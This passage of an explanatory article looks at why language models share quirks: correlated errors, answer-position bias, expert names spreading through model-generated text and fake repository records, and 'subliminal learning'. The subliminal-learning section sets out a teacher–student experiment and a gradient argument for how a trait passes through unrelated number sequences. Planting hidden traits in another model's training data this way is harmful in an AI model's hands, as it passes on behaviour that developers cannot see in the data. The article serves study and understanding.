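When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement looked like noise, but it reappeared as they added models from other companies. Similarly, 40 random forests (classifiers built from decision trees) that predicted people's incomes seemed unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of classifier. The researchers also prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can account for any pattern of agreement. So the low figures could mean either that the chatbots have little in common beyond the questions or that all the chatbots in the sample share the same blind spots.

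The order of the answer options can also create a pattern in which questions models get right. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to different letters. Apart from overall ability, the largest pattern in which questions they got right followed the letter of the correct answer, not the question's content. Much of it came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. The result shows why a test of shared misconceptions should rotate the options, but it doesn't explain how often two models choose the same wrong option, because Ali examined only whether answers were right or wrong.

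### How quirks pass through generated text

Developers often train models on text that other models wrote, which can carry a quirk from one model to another. Brzozowski and Chung describe a clear case from earlier work, in which Brzozowski and others examined models that researchers had fine-tuned on text generated by Claude Sonnet. The name Dr Elena Rodriguez kept appearing in five unrelated subject areas. It had been Claude's default name for an expert before Elena Vasquez, and the fine-tuned models had learned it along with the intended material.

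This can happen even when a developer doesn't choose to train on another model's output. Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records on Zenodo, a research repository run by CERN, that claimed to come from two journals that don't exist. They searched by journal, not by author, yet the most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. On ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers, they found a paper that lists both Vasquez and Gemini's Aris Thorne as authors. A company that collects web pages for pretraining may include such records, and its model could then learn names that originated with two competitors' models. Nobody has measured how much this contributes to the names current models use.

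#### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. Their basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give one copy of a language model a trait, such as an obsession with cats. This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to produce sequences of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
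3. Fine-tune another copy of the original model, the student, on those sequences.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher.

The first student names cats more often, although its training data contained only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found that such preferences mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

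A simplified calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose both models start with weights w, and learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each weight on each output for the number prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one training step of rate h towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by

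hJᵀJd.

The dot product of this change with d is h|Jd|², which can't be negative, so the student's weights move partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even though the prompts have nothing to do with cats. If the student starts from unrelated weights, the difference between the outputs is no longer Jd, and nothing makes the student move towards the teacher.

However, sharing a start doesn't guarantee a visible effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) repeats the experiment with different fine-tuning methods. With LoRA, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on whether the student saw similar instructions in training and testing. These results don't contradict the calculation, which covers only one small step and doesn't show whether the student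 will move far enough to change its answers.

The student may also acquire more than the teacher's own trait, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the effect spreads among groups of related traits. Early in training, similar traits tend to strengthen together, and they become more distinct later.

Subliminal learning requires models to have a shared starting point, so it is a more plausible explanation for quirks shared by models built on the same base than for those shared by Claude, Gemini and GPT, unless these have a common ancestor that their developers haven't disclosed. The lighthouse stories don't require a hidden signal, because a model trained on another chatbot's fiction can learn the name Elias directly from the text, whatever weights it started from.
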